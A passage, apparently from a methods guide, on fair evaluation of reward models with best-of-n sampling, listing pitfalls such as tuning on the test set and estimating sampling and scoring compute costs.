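| An aggregation rule fixed in advance for each PRM | Tuning the rule on the test |
| The labelling generator, completer, training problems and number of labelled solutions | Mismatch, overlap with the test and unequal training data |
| Paired intervals over problems, with the tie rule and grader named | Leads that are only noise |

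Publishing which candidate each reward model chose for each problem costs almost nothing and lets other researchers run their own paired tests.

Sampling takes the most compute. With 500 problems, three generators and 128 solutions per problem, a team needs 192,000 solutions, 48 times as many as for best-of-8 with one generator. Each new reward model then has to score them all. At the speeds Lee and colleagues measured, scoring would take about three hours with their generative ORM and less than two minutes with a classifier.

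A strong generator that reasons at length uses the most tokens. At 10,000 tokens per solution, its 64,000 solutions take 640 million. A team with a limited budget can stop at n = 32 and spread the same number of samples over four times as many problems, which halves the standard error.
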